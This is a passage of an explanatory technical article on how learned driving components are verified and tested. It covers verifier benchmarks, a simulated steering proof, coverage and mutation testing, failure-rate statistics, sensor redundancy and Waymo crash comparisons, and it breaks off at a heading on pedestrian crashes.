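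Reluplex avoids trying most combinations of ReLU cases. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains that the algorithm lets a ReLU's input and output be temporarily inconsistent, fixes inconsistencies as it goes, and splits a ReLU into its two cases only when necessary. Katz and colleagues tested it on ACAS Xu, a prototype system that tells aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 ReLUs and only five inputs, but were about ten times larger than the largest networks earlier methods could analyse.

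Verification takes more computation as the number of inputs or units grows. Splitting each of five inputs into 16 pieces gives about a million combinations, and even a tiny colour picture of 84 by 28 pixels has 7,056 inputs. For pictures, verifiers therefore usually split on the states of the ReLUs instead. They only need to split a ReLU that is active for some inputs in the set and inactive for others. A wider set leaves more ReLUs to split, so a network that is easy to verify for tiny changes to a picture can be impossible to verify in practice for large ones.

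### What verifiers could do in 2025 and 2026

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. For each problem, a verifier has a limited time to determine whether a given network meets a given requirement. α,β-CROWN, which combines improved CROWN bounds with branch and bound, won in 2025 against six other tools (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). It won again in 2026 against 12 others, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). The table gives its 2026 results on five sets of problems.

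| Network | Size | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 ReLUs, 5 inputs | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Adaptive cruise control | – | 34 | 16 | 0 |
| Small object detector (reduced YOLOv2) | 8,112 inputs | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million parameters | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million parameters | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Small networks can now be verified much faster. Some of the ACAS Xu problems originally took days or never finished, but three tools now solve all 186 with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

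What a verifier can prove depends on more than the number of parameters. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its problems let only one pixel change. The traffic-sign networks are much smaller, and the best of them classified 96% of German signs correctly, yet no tool proved any of the 45 requirements. These networks use units that jump between −1 and 1, which probably makes the networks easier to fool and their outputs harder to bound.

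Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe such networks for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. One network classified 84% of test pictures correctly, and a verifier could prove 66% of them robust to changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range. For changes of up to 8/255, or about 3%, the corresponding network classified only 57% correctly, and the verifier could prove only 35% robust.

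A verifier is software and can be wrong. In 2026 the organisers counted 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for α,β-CROWN. On adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN reported proofs for 34 of the 50 problems, while two other tools reported counterexamples for 17, so at least one problem received both answers. The rules allow this when the counterexample breaks the requirement only within a rounding tolerance of 0.0001. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) reports errors in the design and code of earlier tools for certifying robustness. Anyone who relies on a proof should have an independent tool check it.

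### Blending clear and foggy pictures

Most proofs about images allow every pixel to change independently by a small amount, which describes weather poorly. Allowing changes large enough to turn day into night would also include many images that no camera could record. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) instead describes a range of weather with a single number.

They worked in the CARLA simulator on two roads, a highway loop and an urban arterial road. A network steered a simulated Tesla Model 3 using one front camera, while ordinary code held the speed at 8.94 metres per second (20 miles an hour). For each road they trained one network on clear conditions and another on a mixture that added fog, night and low sun. To keep the networks small enough to verify, they trained a larger network and then trained smaller ones to imitate it. The highway networks have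 5,152 and 15,456 ReLUs, and the arterial ones 50,944 and 101,888.

At each chosen position on the road, the simulator rendered a clear picture and a degraded one from exactly the same viewpoint. The researchers then blended the two:

*x*(*s*) = *x*_clear + *s* × (*x*_degraded − *x*_clear), with *s* from 0 to 1

The verifier only has to cover the range of *s*, not thousands of separate pixels. Ghalan and colleagues cut this range into 16 pieces, used CROWN to bound the steering angle on each, and took the worst result. With only four pieces, one bound was 7% above the limit.

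### From lane width to steering tolerance

The limit comes from the width of the lane. The lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car 2.164 metres, so a centred car has (3.5 − 2.164)/2 = 0.668 metres to spare on each side.

A car with wheelbase *L* that holds a small steering error Δδ, in radians, over a distance *s* moves sideways by about Δδ × *s*²/(2*L*). At speed *v*, it covers *s* = *v* × *T* in *T* seconds, which gives a sideways distance of:

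*y* = *v*²*T*²Δδ / (2*L*)

*T* is the reaction horizon, the time that a steering error is assumed to last before the car either corrects it or leaves the lane because of it. Ghalan and colleagues use 1.85 seconds. With *y* = 0.668 m, *L* = 3.005 m and *v* = 8.9408 m/s, the largest tolerable error is:

Δδ = (2 × 3.005 m × 0.668 m) / (8.9408 m/s × 1.85 s)² = 4.015 m² / 273.6 m² = 0.0147 radians

The tolerance of 0.0147 radians is about 0.84 degrees. The network outputs steering as a fraction of a maximum of 70 degrees, or 1.222 radians, so the tolerance in the network's units is 0.0147/1.222 = 0.0120.

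The tolerance shrinks with the square of the speed. At 60 miles an hour, with the same horizon, it would be a ninth as large, or less than a tenth of a degree. The highway result therefore applies to a car travelling far below normal highway speed.

### Proof compared with driving

Ghalan and colleagues applied the tolerance to the steering deviation averaged over all positions on a lap, not to single pictures, because a brief error that soon reverses barely moves the car. They let *s* take a different value at each position. They call a network "certified" for a condition if no choice of these values can push the average beyond 0.0120. The term does not mean the network is approved for road use.

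They also drove three laps with each network in each condition at full strength. The table leaves out clear conditions, where the deviation is zero by definition.

| Road and training | Condition | Largest distance from lane centre | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear only | Fog | 0.40 m | certified |
| | Night | left lane | not certified |
| | Low sun | left lane | not certified |
| Highway, mixed | Fog | 0.11 m | certified |
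| | Night | 0.26 m | certified |
| | Low sun | 0.16 m | certified |
| Arterial, clear only | Fog | left lane | not certified |
| | Night | left lane | not certified |
| | Low sun | left lane | not certified |
| Arterial, mixed | Fog | 0.59 m | not certified |
| | Night | 0.30 m | not certified |
| | Low sun | 0.67 m | certified |

The verifier's result matched the driving in 10 of the 12 cases, and no certified network left its lane. In the other two, the network drove safely but failed verification because the verifier allowed *s* to vary along the road. Loose bounds did not cause these failures, since Ghalan and colleagues found actual sequences of strengths that exceeded the tolerance by 18% in fog and 21% at night. Such variation is realistic for fog but not for darkness, which does not change every few metres.

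The six highway results are weaker evidence than they look, because Ghalan and colleagues used that road to choose the averaging rule and the reaction horizon. They fitted the horizon to the steering errors at which laps began to fail. They report that the highway verdicts stay the same over a 1.7-fold range of horizons, which makes an accidental fit less likely. The arterial road is a fairer test because they reused the horizon there unchanged. The verifier's verdicts matched the driving results in four of six cases on that road.

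The paper claims that verification found failures between the test cases. For the arterial network trained in clear conditions, the average deviation in fog was 0.69 of the tolerance at full strength but 1.01 at *s* = 0.41. In low sun, it was 0.37 at full strength and 1.87 at *s* = 0.60. The network would have passed a check at full strength alone in both conditions, although the car left its lane in both.

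However, the car left its lane at full strength, where the calculated deviation was within the tolerance, so a larger deviation at some other strength cannot explain that failure. The verifier's result may be correct for the wrong reason, and Ghalan and colleagues leave driving at intermediate strengths to future work. The fog figure is also only just over the limit, and a horizon of 1.83 seconds instead of 1.85 would bring it under.

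### What the steering proof does not cover

An equal blend of a clear picture and a foggy one differs from a picture of fog at half the density. In the standard fog model, if full fog has a density of 0.03 per metre, an object 100 metres away keeps 22% of its contrast in fog of half that density but 52% in the blend. At 20 metres, the figures are 74% and 77%. No single value of *s* matches the thinner fog at both distances. A blend of day and night is even less realistic, because it combines sunlight with the beam of the car's headlights.

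Ghalan and colleagues had evidence that such differences matter. They first tried a mathematical fog model that reproduced the simulator's fog fairly well, but abandoned it because the network reacted far more strongly to it than to the rendered fog. To test whether the blends have the same problem, one could render several fog densities from the same viewpoints and compare the network's steering on the rendered images with its steering on the blends.

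They exaggerate the proof's advantage over testing when they point out that ten strengths at each of the arterial road's 133 positions would give 10¹³³ combinations, far too many to drive. The criterion is an average, so the worst combination is the worst strength at each position. A tester could find it by running the network on 1,330 blended pictures, ten for each position. The proof's real advantage is that it also covers every strength between those ten.

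A bound on individual pictures does not prove that a whole drive is safe. The verified positions are about 14 metres apart, and the proof does not cover the pictures in between or the views the camera would record if the car drifted away from those positions. An average deviation within the tolerance can also hide a local failure. If the network deviated by five times the tolerance at ten positions in a row, about 16 seconds of driving, and not at all elsewhere, the average would be 0.38 times the tolerance.

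Finally, the criterion measures how far a condition changes the steering, not whether the steering was right to begin with. The mixed-trained arterial network strayed 0.40 metres from the lane centre even in clear conditions. It was certified for low sun, but on the road in that condition it used all of the 0.668 metres available. The proof could serve as evidence in a safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, alongside driving tests that cover what the proof leaves out.

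### Proofs for object detectors

A detector is harder to verify than a steering network because it outputs many boxes and scores, and ordinary code then removes weak and duplicate detections. *VerifIoU* (2024) considers a simpler case, a network that outputs one box around a runway in a picture taken from an aircraft. The method bounds the position of each side of the box for all allowed changes to the picture and then calculates the smallest possible overlap (IoU) with the correct box.

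The lower bound on IoU can be loose or tight. Suppose a pedestrian's label is 40 pixels wide, and the verifier proves that the left and right sides of the predicted box are each within 5 pixels of the correct position. Assume the height is exact. If the verifier bounds each quantity separately, the intersection is at least 30 pixels wide and the union at most 60, which gives an IoU of at least 0.5. This bound is loose because no single box produces both extremes. The worst possible box is 30 pixels wide and inside the label, with an IoU of 0.75. *VerifIoU* gives a way to calculate this tighter bound, but leaves standard detectors such as YOLO and the removal of duplicate boxes to future work.

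*LipSSD* (2026) cites a later proof by Nirala and Sarkar for a modified YOLOv2 runway detector on 128-by-128-pixel images, and concludes that formal verification is not yet applicable to large detectors and datasets. The competition's YOLOv2 network is also a reduced version, and it takes 52-by-52-pixel images. The competition requires only that at least one box still detects the same object with enough confidence, so a proof does not rule out additional false detections.

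Sampling can give a weaker guarantee for larger detectors. *COMMIT* (2024) does this for detectors that combine several sensors. It divides a range of changes to the scene into small intervals. For each interval, it runs the detector on many randomly altered inputs and takes the median box. It then uses the spread of the boxes to calculate a lower limit on the IoU that holds with a chosen level of confidence. The guarantee applies to the median box, so the car would have to run the detector many times per picture to benefit from it.

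### Proofs for controllers with few inputs

Proofs can cover a much wider range of inputs when those inputs are a few physical quantities. One set of competition problems covers nine control tasks with two to six inputs, such as positions and speeds. The verifier must check the requirement over the entire range of states, not just near a few examples. Three tools solved all 12 problems. There is no equivalent check for a camera network, because nobody can define the set of all pictures that contain a pedestrian.

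The requirement is also easier to state for a controller, and it can cover a whole drive. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) examines a network that controls a car on a straight highway. The paper derives the conditions under which an action is safe, using a logic for systems that combine software with physical motion. Engineers can then prove that the network always meets these conditions, or have a monitor enforce them while the car drives. The resulting guarantee has no time limit, unlike those from methods that simulate a fixed number of steps ahead.

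A simplified example shows how. A car at speed *v* approaches a stationary obstacle at distance *d* and can brake at *b*. It is safe as long as *d* ≥ *v*²/(2*b*). If it accelerates at *a* for one control step of τ seconds, it is still safe afterwards only if:

*d* − (*v*τ + *a*τ²/2) ≥ (*v* + *a*τ)² / (2*b*)

If the network brakes at *b* whenever this inequality fails, and otherwise accelerates at no more than *a*, a car that starts safe will still be safe after any number of steps. The verifier only has to check a network with two inputs, *d* and *v*. At 50 kilometres an hour, with *b* = 6 and *a* = 2 metres per second squared and steps of 0.1 seconds, the network must brake once the obstacle is closer than about 18 metres.

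A learned planner for city traffic is closer to a camera network in this respect. If it takes in four values for each of 20 road users at 20 moments, it has 1,600 inputs, not counting the map. Whether its plan is safe also depends on what the other road users do next, so a proof needs assumptions about how hard they might brake or how suddenly they might turn.

Even the two-input proof assumes that *d* is correct, so it does not protect against an obstacle that perception places too far away.

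## How much testing is enough?

Proofs are practical for small networks and for controllers with a few inputs. For other learned components, testers have to decide when to stop testing. They can use coverage, by listing what the tests should exercise and stopping when they have exercised most of it. Or they can use statistics, by counting failures in a random sample of driving and calculating how high the true failure rate could still be.

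### Neuron coverage in a network of four units

Neuron coverage (NC) counts a unit as activated if its output rises above a threshold *t* in at least one test:

NC = (number of units with an output above *t* in some test) / (number of units)

The test tool DeepXplore introduced it in 2017, as Kim, Humbatova and colleagues recount in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026). Suppose a tiny network detects pedestrians from a single number *x*, the contrast between a person and the background. It runs from −1 (much darker) to 1 (much brighter). The network has four units:

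*n*₁ = max(0, *x*)

*n*₂ = max(0, −*x*)

*n*₃ = max(0, *x* − 0.5)

*n*₄ = max(0, −*x* − 0.5)

score = 2*n*₁ + *n*₂ − *n*₃ + *n*₄

The detector reports a pedestrian if the score is at least 0.5. It must detect everyone with a contrast of at least 0.3 in either direction.

| Test | *n*₁ | *n*₂ | *n*₃ | *n*₄ | Score | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* = 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 1.3 | yes |
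| *x* = −0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.3 | 1.1 | yes |
| *x* = −0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | no |

With a threshold of 0, the test at 0.8 activates *n*₁ and *n*₃, and the test at −0.8 activates *n*₂ and *n*₄. The network passes both tests, which together reach 100% coverage, but it misses a person with a contrast of −0.4. Adding that failing input would not raise the coverage, because the test at −0.8 has already activated *n*₂.

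High coverage is easy to reach in larger networks too. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs reached close to 100% coverage, and reports that there was still unusual behaviour to find.

Researchers have therefore proposed finer measures. One divides each unit's output range into sections and counts how many the tests reach. With four equal sections between 0 and 1, no test in the two-test set puts *n*₂ between 0.25 and 0.5, so a tester using this measure would try an input like −0.4. Boundary coverage counts outputs outside the range that occurred in training. Other measures record the units with the highest outputs in each layer, or combinations of units. But a fault in a real network can depend on thousands of units at once, and no test set can cover all their combinations.

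### Do tests with more coverage find more faults?

The main argument for coverage comes from tools that use it to guide a search. *DeepHunter* (2018) alters existing inputs and keeps the altered versions that reach new internal states. It raised boundary coverage from 0.7% to 10.3% in one image network and from 0.04% to 3.1% in another. A search can therefore reach states that ordinary tests miss, but these results do not show that those states contain more faults.

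Many coverage measures also give higher values for sets of adversarial pictures than for ordinary test pictures. Some researchers have taken this as a sign that coverage tracks faults, but *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) offers a different explanation. Adversarial pictures exist almost everywhere in the space these measures divide up, while natural pictures are sparse. A tool that searches for adversarial pictures will therefore find faults and raise coverage at the same time, without the coverage helping it find them.

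Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested neuron coverage by adding a reward for higher coverage to an adversarial attack. The modified attack found fewer defects, produced less natural pictures, and pushed the network's outputs towards a narrower range of answers. Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, used DeepHunter's pictures to retrain networks. According to *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), the quality of the networks did not rise with coverage, and DeepHunter was less effective than an attack that followed the network's gradients.

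Other studies also cast doubt on coverage as a measure of test quality. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found a weak negative correlation (−0.16 to −0.29) between neuron coverage and a robustness score on two sets of small images. Most of the coverage measures correlated with one another, so using several adds little information. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared the coverage of different test sets with the number of faults they revealed, and concluded that coverage was a poor indicator of faults. *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing* (2023) found coverage ineffective for deciding which tests to run first.

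A newer measure, Neural Coverage, avoids thresholds by adding up how much the units' outputs vary and how they vary together. Kim and colleagues object that its value can fall when the tester adds tests. For example, if two tests give a unit the outputs 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, although the larger set tests more. To prevent such drops, the measure's designers ignore any test that lowers the value, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled one test set 20 times, the lowest value was 10.4% below the highest. The measure also has no maximum, so a tester can use it to guide a search but not to decide when to stop.

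None of these experiments shows that neuron coverage predicts faults in a pedestrian detector, a path predictor or a planner. Tian and colleagues found that neuron coverage varied with the steering angle in one of three steering networks, but a change in steering angle is not necessarily a fault.

### Surprise adequacy

Surprise adequacy measures how unusual a single input is for a network, by comparing the units' outputs with those that the training data produced. One version uses the Mahalanobis distance:

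*D*(*x*) = √((*a*(*x*) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*a*(*x*) − μ))

Here *a*(*x*) is the list of outputs for input *x*, μ is the average list for the training data, and Σ is a matrix that describes how the outputs vary together. With only one unit, *D* is the number of standard deviations the output is from the average. If the unit's average output for pedestrians in the training data is 2.0, with a standard deviation of 0.5, a test picture with an output of 2.25 has a surprise of 0.5, and one with an output of 4.1 has a surprise of 4.2.

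To turn this into a coverage measure, the tester chooses an upper limit, divides the range below it into equal intervals and counts how many contain at least one test. With five intervals between 0 and 5, tests with surprises of 0.5, 0.8, 1.4 and 4.2 fall in three of them, so surprise coverage is 60%. The result depends on the limit. With a limit of 10 and ten intervals, the same tests would give 30%.

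Surprise values can help a team choose which recordings to label, because they are more likely to learn something from an unusual picture. But a network can also be wrong about an unsurprising picture. If labellers left out children in prams throughout the training data, the network may ignore a pram in a test picture while producing ordinary outputs. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* included two versions of surprise coverage in its comparison, and its negative conclusion applies to them too. It does not support using surprise coverage as a stopping rule for any driving component.

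### Planting faults in a network

Mutation testing measures directly whether a test set can find faults. The tester makes many faulty copies of a network, called mutants, and runs the test set on each. The test set "kills" a mutant if the mutant performs clearly worse on it than the original network does. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed.

For example, a team could remove every wheelchair user from a pedestrian detector's training data and retrain it. If this mutant scores as well on the test set as the original, the test set could not have revealed that gap in the training data. Other mutants might be trained with wrong labels or a badly chosen setting, or have their parameters altered.

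Kim and colleagues made 101 mutants of an image classifier with DeepCrime, a tool that imitates common developer mistakes. The ordinary test set detected 44 of them. The researchers then altered the test images so that the original network still gave the same answers but was closer to changing them. The altered set detected 46. This difference is too small to matter, but more than half of the mutants went undetected by both sets. Some of those may have had no real fault, since a change in training doesn't always make a network worse.

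Training the same network twice gives slightly different results, so the tester has to train each mutant several times to tell whether the mutation caused a drop in performance. Training 100 mutants five times each takes 500 training runs. Changing the parameters of an already trained network takes less computation, but the resulting faults look less like developers' mistakes.

Mutation testing could work for any learned component that a team can retrain, including predictors and planners. But the 101 mutants provide evidence about only one image classifier. A test set that detects planted faults may still miss real ones, and Kim and colleagues note that researchers lack a comprehensive collection of real faults to check this against.

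### Covering the operating conditions

Testers can measure coverage of driving conditions as well as coverage of the network. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021) includes in the ODD every factor that may affect the system's performance, such as sun angle or road friction, and all possible combinations of these factors. Four factors with three values each give 3⁴ = 81 combinations. A covering array, the set of tests used in combinatorial testing, needs only nine tests to include every pair of values from different factors.

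| Test | Light | Weather | Person | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | day | dry | adult | on a crossing |
| 2 | day | rain | child | between parked cars |
| 3 | day | fog | wheelchair user | at the kerb |
| 4 | dusk | dry | child | at the kerb |
| 5 | dusk | rain | wheelchair user | on a crossing |
| 6 | dusk | fog | adult | between parked cars |
| 7 | night | dry | wheelchair user | between parked cars |
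| 8 | night | rain | adult | at the kerb |
| 9 | night | fog | child | on a crossing |

The six pairs of factors have nine combinations each, and each of these 54 combinations appears exactly once. A detector that fails on all wheelchair users in fog will fail test 3. But the array contains only 36 of the 108 combinations of three values. A detector that misses children in rain at night would pass all nine tests, because the only test with rain at night shows an adult.

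Full coverage also applies only to the listed factors. If nobody thought to list reflections from wet roads, the array can be complete without including any. Zhang and colleagues know of no method that defines an ODD completely.

Input distribution coverage uses a generative network to find the factors. The network compresses the inputs into a few features, and the measure counts the combinations of those features that appear in the tests. According to Kim and colleagues, this measure correlates strongly with fault detection, unlike neuron coverage. But the features have no names, so a tester who finds a missing combination may not know which scenes to film.

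The closest evidence on coverage of conditions for driving components is Sahu and Carlan's experiment with enlarged perception test sets, but it cannot separate the effect of coverage from the effect of choosing difficult pictures. Testers can build arrays for planners in the same way, using speeds, gaps and manoeuvres, but there is no comparable evidence that higher coverage finds more faults in planners.

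### The rule of three

Coverage does not give a failure rate, even when it does help to find faults. For that, a tester needs a random sample. Suppose a component fails in a share *p* of encounters, and that the encounters are independent of one another. The probability that it gets through *n* encounters without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The tester looks for the value of *p* at which this probability is only 5%:

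(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For a small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

According to the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in *n* encounters can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. For 300 encounters, that limit is about 1%. The confidence level means that if the true rate were 1% or more, 300 encounters would pass without a failure at most about 5% of the time. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, and two raise it to about 6.3/*n*.

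Suppose a company requires its pedestrian detector to miss fewer than one encounter in a million, where a miss means that it doesn't detect the person in time for the car to brake. The team needs three million encounters without a miss. If a test car meets 100 pedestrians an hour, this takes 30,000 hours of driving, or 300 days for ten cars that each drive ten hours a day. Someone must also check the recordings for people the detector missed, which at one minute per encounter takes another 50,000 hours.

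The requirement is not excessive. A thousand taxis driving ten hours a day in the same traffic would have 365 million encounters a year, so a detector that barely met the requirement could miss 365 people a year.

Fatal crashes are rarer still. Ghalan and colleagues cite a calculation for an interstate with one fatal accident per 662 million kilometres. By the rule of three, a system would have to drive about 2 billion kilometres without a fatal accident to show that its fatal accident rate is no higher. It would take 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 50 kilometres an hour, 45 years to cover that distance.

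The calculation that Ghalan and colleagues cite requires an even greater distance, 6.62 billion kilometres, to show an improvement at the usual 5% significance level. Human drivers would average ten fatal accidents over that distance. A system with four or fewer would be significantly better, since human drivers would do that well by chance only about 3% of the time. Zhang and colleagues call this kind of validation by mileage infeasible.

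### When the calculation is wrong

The rule of three assumes that every encounter provides new information. But pedestrians on the same drive share the same light, weather, streets and dirt on the lens. A detector that misses one of them is more likely to miss the next, in addition to the repeated misses of one person in successive pictures. If each drive contains *m* encounters whose results have a correlation of ρ, a common approximation for the effective number of encounters is:

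*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Suppose the team's three million encounters come from 30,000 drives with 100 pedestrians each. If the correlation between encounters in the same drive is 0.1, they provide as much evidence as about 275,000 independent encounters. The team could claim a miss rate below one in 92,000 rather than one in a million. More drives in different places would help more than longer drives.

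Changing the software also invalidates the result. If engineers retrain the detector after two million encounters, the next million do not complete the required three million, because they test a different network. The team can run the new version on the old recordings, but those recordings are no longer a fair sample if the engineers have learned from them. Suppose the detector misses one woman in the three million encounters and the engineers add her pictures to the training data. If the new version then finds everyone, that does not count as a run without failures, because the engineers changed the detector to pass that test.

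Even a large sample can be misleading if it differs from real traffic. Suppose 5% of encounters on the road happen in heavy rain, but the test cars were not driven on those days. If the detector misses one person in 10,000 in heavy rain, those misses alone amount to five per million encounters overall, and three million test encounters in dry weather cannot reveal them.

### Testing rare cases more often

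The principle of importance sampling also works with recordings, if a team films difficult cases on purpose and then corrects for how common they are. If *wᵢ* is the share of group *i* among real encounters and *pᵢ* the miss rate in that group, the overall miss rate is:

*p* = Σ *wᵢpᵢ*

Suppose 1% of encounters involve someone wearing dark clothes in the rain at night. The team records 10,000 of these encounters, and the detector misses 20 people, or 0.2%. This group alone contributes 0.01 × 0.002, or 20 misses per million encounters, so the detector has clearly failed the requirement. A random sample of 10,000 encounters would contain only about 100 such people and would probably show no misses.

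The method saves much less work if the detector is good. Even if the detector misses nothing in the 10,000 difficult encounters, they could still add as much as 0.01 × 3/10,000, or three per million, to the overall miss rate. The team would also have to put an upper bound on the miss rate in the other 99% of encounters, which again takes about three million encounters without other evidence about them. The shares need to be right too, because the contribution from difficult cases doubles if they make up 2% of traffic instead of 1%.

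The correction works only if the team samples randomly within each group. An optimiser that searches for critical scenarios picks the worst cases it can find, so the team can't tell how often the failures it finds would occur in real traffic.

In a simulator, testers can also divide a rare event into less rare stages, a method called multilevel splitting. Suppose one simulated drive in 100 brings the car within 10 metres of a pedestrian at a dangerous speed. The tester saves those moments and restarts the simulation from them many times with random variations. If one restart in 100 brings the car within 2 metres, and one in 100 of the restarts from there ends in a collision, the collision rate is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million drives. A few thousand runs per stage are enough for a rough estimate of the collision rate in the simulator, which may differ from the rate on the road.

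### Using earlier evidence

Bayesian statistics lets a team combine new tests with what it already knows. The team starts with a probability for each possible failure rate and updates these probabilities after each test. If it first treats all low rates as equally plausible, *n* encounters without a failure give the same limit as before, 3/*n*. Earlier tests can then count as additional encounters at a reduced weight *w*:

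limit = 3 / (*w* × *n*_old + *n*_new)

Suppose the previous version of the detector had two million encounters without a miss. If the team counts them at half weight, the new version needs two million encounters instead of three million. At full weight, it would need one million.

Choosing *w* is difficult. Full weight assumes that retraining did not make the detector worse in any way, which is what the new tests should establish. Running both versions on the same recordings provides some evidence. If their outputs differ for many people, a high weight is hard to defend. But even two versions that agree on every recording may differ on people not in the recordings. A company that publishes such a result should therefore also give the limit for *w* = 0, so readers can see how much depends on the new tests.

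### Multiplying the failure rates of two sensors

Redundancy seems to reduce the amount of testing needed the most. Suppose a camera detector and a lidar detector each miss one person in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both miss the same person in one in a million encounters (0.001 × 0.001). Showing that a detector's miss rate is below one in 1,000 takes only 3,000 encounters without a miss, so testing each detector separately appears a thousand times easier than testing the pair together.

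But the exact probability is:

P(both miss) = P(camera misses) × P(lidar misses, given that the camera misses)

The second factor is one in 1,000 only if the misses are independent, and difficult conditions often affect both sensors. Suppose 1% of encounters happen in thick fog, where each detector misses 5% of people, and that each misses about one person in 2,000 the rest of the time. Each detector's overall miss rate is then about one in 1,000. In fog, both detectors miss the same person in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of encounters, or 25 per million encounters overall. Multiplying the two overall miss rates gives one per million, which is too low by a factor of about 25, even though the misses within the fog are independent.

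Distance has a similar effect, because a person far away fills few pixels and returns few laser points. The detectors may also share a cause of failure in the software, such as training labels made by the same people or a single tracker that processes both detectors' results.

To check directly whether the camera and lidar fail independently, the team would have to look at people the camera missed and count how many the lidar also missed. Showing that this share is below one in 1,000 takes 3,000 camera misses. If the camera misses one person per 1,000 encounters, collecting that many misses takes three million encounters, as many as testing the combined system directly. The team can shorten this by recording in fog or at long range, but then it measures only the common causes of failure that it thought of. Redundancy can make a car much safer, but multiplying the two failure rates does not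 show how much safer.

### Crash rates of driverless fleets

Some fleets have now driven enough miles for their crash rates to be compared with those of human drivers. In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers, published *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), which compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas and years. Per mile, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people would report to the police.

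The study covers about 50 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Companies had to report even trivial contacts, so the researchers removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes. They then read the remaining reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Across all companies, 22% of the 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged met this standard. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of them.

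Waymo's robotaxis had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) also gives these figures. With 64 crashes, chance alone means the true reduction could be anywhere from roughly 60% to 76%. The result also depends on the researchers' judgement, but not heavily. If they had counted 50% more Waymo crashes, the reduction would still have been 53%. Many human drivers fail to report crashes that they should, so the comparison may understate Waymo's advantage.

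The reduction varied by city. It was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers. Waymo was the only company to provide its driverless mileage, so IIHS could not calculate rates for the others.

Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers, which covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. It reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The company has an interest in the result, but it releases the underlying data so that others can check it. Its human benchmark accounts for where the cars drive but not for the time of day. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to compare fatal crashes alone meaningfully, which is consistent with the mileage calculation.

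These are strong results for the fleet, but they do not verify its pedestrian detector. Waymo lists seven crashes that injured a pedestrian in 271.3 million miles, compared with 93 expected for human drivers. With 95% confidence, the rate is below about one per 20 million miles, which is also an upper limit on how often a missed pedestrian has led to an injury in these cars. The crash count leaves out every case where the detector missed someone and lidar, tracking or a low speed prevented the injury, so two detectors with very different miss rates could have led to the same seven crashes.

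The miles also come from many versions of the software, combined because smaller groups would give less certain results. If Waymo replaced the detector, the record would at first contain no miles with the new one. Before each release, Waymo uses separate tests and a safety case to decide whether the new version is safe enough.

The record also doesn't cover other conditions. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, and its cities have little snow. California later suspended the company's driverless freeway service after several incidents, including one in which a car drove into a construction zone, according to SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up*. An opinion piece in Streetsblog points out that crash rates also miss some failures, such as blocking an ambulance or passing a stopped school bus. If a car maker bought Waymo's detector and used it with a different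 camera, tracker and planner, the car maker would need new evidence for both the detector and the car.

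## Which components failed in recalls and crashes?

Recall filings can sometimes show whether a car failed to detect something, predicted its movement wrongly or chose a bad path, which crash rates cannot show. A company that finds a safety defect in vehicles on US roads must describe it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, which publishes the report. The company writes the report on a form with separate fields for the defect, its cause and the remedy. In five recalls between February 2024 and June 2026, Waymo left the cause field blank or marked it "not reported", so any explanation is in the description of the defect or the timeline of events.

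### Two crashes involving pedestrians

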